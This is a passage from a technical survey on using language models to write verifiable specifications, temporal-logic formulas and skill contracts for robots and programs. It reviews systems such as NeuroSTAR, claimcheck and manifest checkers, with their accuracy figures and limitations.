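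Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues then built the checks into an automatic loop called LLM4Cap, described in *Toward a Method to Generate Capability Ontologies from Natural Language Descriptions* (2024). The loop returns each error to the model for correction and hands the result to a person if the same step fails again. An expert also reviews every ontology that passes, a step the team calls "indispensable". The loop cannot supply a limit that the original description left out.

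### Translating rules into logic

More recent work translates rules into temporal logic. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists three safeguards for this step: grammar checks, estimates of the model's confidence, and structures that represent spatial relations. Several failure modes remain even with these. One is ambiguity. An instruction like "first go to A, then go to B and stay there" has at least two readings:

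- F(A ∧ F G B), which lets the robot visit B before A as well
- (¬B U A) ∧ F(A ∧ F G B), which does not

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares such readings automatically. Its system uses two language models, each at two levels of randomness, to write four candidate formulas. It turns each formula into an automaton and searches for sequences of events that one formula accepts and another rejects. A language model then judges which of these sequences fit the original text, and the models that wrote the formulas revise them.

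The table shows how often the final formula was equivalent to the reference. The single-model figures are averages over the same models, each with the same number of worked examples in its prompt:

| Benchmark | Single model | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, without ambiguous timing | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic patterns | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic patterns, without ambiguous timing | 97.4% | 100% |

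Removing the ambiguous texts improved the results more than NeuroSTAR did, so the wording of a rule deserves at least as much attention as the translation method. In one benchmark, 76% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so Saha and colleagues removed them before testing.

Real rules are much harder to formalize than the robot instructions. The instructions averaged 9 words, while the sections of Virginia's driving code in a further test averaged 273. The four generators initially agreed on the meaning of 86.7% of the instructions but only 25% of the laws. No reference formulas existed for the laws, so for each law, people examined one short sequence of events that broke the final formula and judged whether it also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 laws (84%).

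The test can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but a formula that leaves out half the law's prohibitions can still pass. So if the reviewers judged correctly, at most 84% of the formulas were fully right, and the true share could be much lower.

The formulas also lost details that the system had no vocabulary for. The law on aggressive driving lists offences such as speeding and following too closely, but the formula contained only one proposition, "aggressive driving". Limits in feet or miles per hour often disappeared in the same way. For a robot, "stay 1.5 metres away from people" might become "never be too close", and somebody would still have to write code to define "too close".

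If all four generators produce the same wrong formula, NeuroSTAR finds no disagreement and accepts it. Saha and colleagues allowed this because, in their tests, unanimous answers were much more often right than wrong.

### When code and specification share a mistake

The risk of false agreement grows when one model writes both the program and its specification. The probability that a faulty program passes is

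P(program is faulty) × P(specification has a matching fault | program is faulty)

If the contract and the code each have a 10% chance of containing a particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, both will contain it in 1% of cases. If both mistakes come from one misunderstanding of the request, that figure can approach 10%, and a perfect verifier does not reduce it.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports that the model mistral-large left out the same condition, a guard for partial approvals, in both JavaScript and TLA+, a formal specification language. The repetition suggests that the model misunderstood the requirement rather than struggled with one of the languages.

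A model can also copy a mistake into the specification from code it reads. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a specification, and a verifier checked the program against it. If the specification is faithful, a faulty program should fail this check. Human programmers had written all the programs for contests, and 903 were faulty.

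| Model | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | Specification followed the faulty code | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |

Few faulty programs passed, but many failed because their specification was wrong or too complex to evaluate. The team could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. With GPT-5.5, only 126 of 500 correct programs passed, about seven times the rate for faulty ones. A failure was therefore weak evidence of a fault. The team had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may do better.

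A model that saw only the requirement could not copy the code, but its specifications were harder to verify. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 10.4% of the correct programs passed verification, compared with 25.2% when the model also saw the code.

Another approach, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), separates reading the specification from judging it. One model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the contract described removing the last. The English translation makes the mismatch obvious, although code that removed the last element would pass verification.

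Claimcheck caught 94.5% of the faulty contracts in a test using the verification language Dafny, and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. All 182 faulty contracts had passed Dafny's verifier. A single model call with the same hints caught 92.3% and accepted 85.6%, so the main benefit of claimcheck was fewer false alarms. This advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model in a variant where the second model was also given the contract.

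*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) also requires the specification to match the request and to have real content, so that a program cannot pass against an empty contract. But none of these comparisons can reveal a hazard missing from the request.

### A sound controller with the wrong obstacles

Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, show how a guarantee can hold for the wrong world. A user describes an area, a starting point, a target and some obstacles in ordinary language. A language model, the coder, turns the description into numbers for Dionysos, a program that computes controllers with a mathematical guarantee. The controller for a simulated vehicle has to satisfy

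x(0) ∈ X₀ ⟹ ∃T: x(T) ∈ Target ∧ ∀t < T: x(t) ∉ O

where x(t) is the vehicle's position and direction, X₀ is the set of starting states and O is the set of obstacles. In words, the vehicle must reach the target and touch no obstacle on the way.

Dionysos divides the vehicle's possible positions and directions into a grid. For each cell and control input, it computes every cell the vehicle might enter next, including any it cannot rule out. It then selects inputs that take the vehicle to the target without entering an obstacle. The guarantee covers the obstacles in the code, whether or not they match the real ones.

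One example in the coder's prompt has a rectangular obstacle from x = 2 to x = 6 and from y = 2.4 to y = 3. If the coder wrote 5 instead of 6 for the right edge, a route through (5.5, 2.7) would satisfy the formula but hit the real obstacle. The opposite mistake, a right edge of 7, might only force the vehicle to take a detour or make the target unreachable.

To catch such errors, a second language model, the checker, compares the code with the user's description. If they differ, it explains the mistake and the coder tries again. Bayat and colleagues tested the system on 20 environments with three wordings each, or 60 instructions:

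| Strategy | Correct results (of 60) |
|---|---|
| The language model plans the route itself | 7 |
| Coder and Dionysos | 34 |
| Coder, checker and Dionysos | 39 |

The checker blocked the other 21 programs "except for a few cases". Even a few misses matter in a safety check. If three wrong programs had slipped through, they would have made up 7% of the 42 that ran. The team's categories also don't include correct programs that the checker blocked, so its false rejection rate is unclear.

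Bayat and colleagues also show a trajectory based on misstated obstacles. The checker had flagged this error, but the team ran the code anyway to illustrate the problem. The controller behaved correctly for the obstacles it received.

The coder and the checker were both ChatGPT-4o, so they could share a misreading. The team allowed only two attempts because in longer loops the coder sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the checker. In the published version, Bayat and colleagues report an 80% success rate, which matches the 16 of 20 environments in which at least one of the three wordings worked. The rate was 65% when counted by instruction, and all three wordings worked in only 10 environments.

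A newer model would probably copy coordinates more reliably. An engineer could also make the check less dependent on language models, for instance by drawing the coded obstacles on a floor plan for the user or comparing them with a laser scan. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues have since turned to translating requests into temporal logic (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, 2026), but somebody still has to compare the formula with the request.

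### Contracts that travel with each skill

A correct contract can become wrong when somebody updates a skill or combines it with another. Qin and colleagues address this with a machine-readable file, called a manifest, for each embodied capability module (ECM), a packaged skill such as navigation or grasping. The manifest has six parts. The table shows how many documented ROS 2 bugs a check of each part predicted, and some bugs count in more than one row:

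| Part | Example entry | Bugs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Positions are in metres, measured from the robot's base | 0 of 5 |
| Behaviour | The gripper must be open at the start | 3 of 6 |
| Resources | The skill needs a wrist camera and sole control of the gripper | 2 of 4 |
| Permissions | The skill works within 0.5 m of people | No documented bugs |
| Recovery | After three failures, a person takes over | 0 of 2 |
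| Version | The skill needs arm driver 3.0 or later | 5 of 7 |

Before the robot runs, a checker compares the manifests with one another, with the robot's equipment and with the site's policy. It can catch mismatches that a check of message types would miss. In one demonstration, a skill gave a position relative to the robot's base, and the next skill read it as relative to the camera, which caused an error of 1.30 metres. In another, two programs sent speed commands to the same wheels. The simulated robot moved 2 to 8 centimetres in four seconds, compared with 37 to 77 centimetres when only one program controlled them.

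Upgrades can cause similar problems. Suppose a new version of a grasping skill accepts the same inputs but now needs a graphics processor and responds to a failed grasp by trying a different one instead of squeezing harder. The interface looks unchanged, but the robot may lack the processor, and other skills may rely on the old recovery behaviour. Qin and colleagues' rules require such a release to get a new major version number and be checked again.

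The checker predicted 10 of 32 documented bugs in ROS 1 and 10 of 16 in ROS 2. Existing checks of message types, communication settings and version numbers predicted at most 19% in either set. The checker raised no false alarms on 16 compositions in which the team had removed the mismatch, but it wrongly rejected one of six real repairs.

The team wrote these contracts after the bugs were known, so knowledge of the failures could have influenced them. To test this, an automated agent derived the relevant entries again from public files, without information about the bugs. It confirmed 20 predictions but not the other three, and the team lowered its ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%.

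The evidence for permissions is much weaker. Qin and colleagues found no documented permission bugs in either set, so they include permissions based on safety standards. Their tests don't show whether the permission check works.

The checker also assumes that manifests are accurate. If a manifest gives distances in metres and the code returns millimetres, the check still passes. This is a particular risk with generated code, because a model might rewrite a skill without updating its manifest, or misunderstand the skill and write the same mistake into both the code and the manifest.

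Nobody has measured how long it takes to write manifests at scale. In the only timed session, a co-author who had not helped design the checker wrote one for a grasping skill in 24 minutes. At that pace, 100 skills would take 40 hours, not counting reviews and updates, but one session by a member of the team is a poor basis for an estimate.

### Can written rules keep up?

Contracts catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. The ROS 1 collection contains 221 bugs. The team excluded those that no interface contract could cover, such as build errors and mistakes inside a single module, and the checker missed 22 of the remaining 32. Homes and hospitals are likely to present more unanticipated problems than a collection of known software bugs.

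Defenders of explicit rules can reply that people can read, correct and extend them. Qin and colleagues' checker originally raised an alarm whenever an interface changed without a new major version number. Reviewers who saw only the interfaces did not reach the same verdicts, so the team deleted the rule. Removing one bad assumption from a neural network would be much harder. A new rule also applies to every later program, whichever model writes it. The checker later predicted four further documented bugs without changes to its rules, although the team had searched for bugs of the kinds it targets.

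A closed list of permitted commands blocks any command not on it, even one that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't block a permitted movement, such as carrying an open cup over a computer, whose side effects nobody foresaw. Somebody has to discover that hazard before anyone can write a rule against it.

Engineers can at least test the rules they already have. They can delete the clamping command from a correct drilling program, raise a depth above its limit, or submit a program that does nothing, and see whether the checker rejects each one. If the version without clamping passes, the clamping rule is too weak or the checker has a bug.
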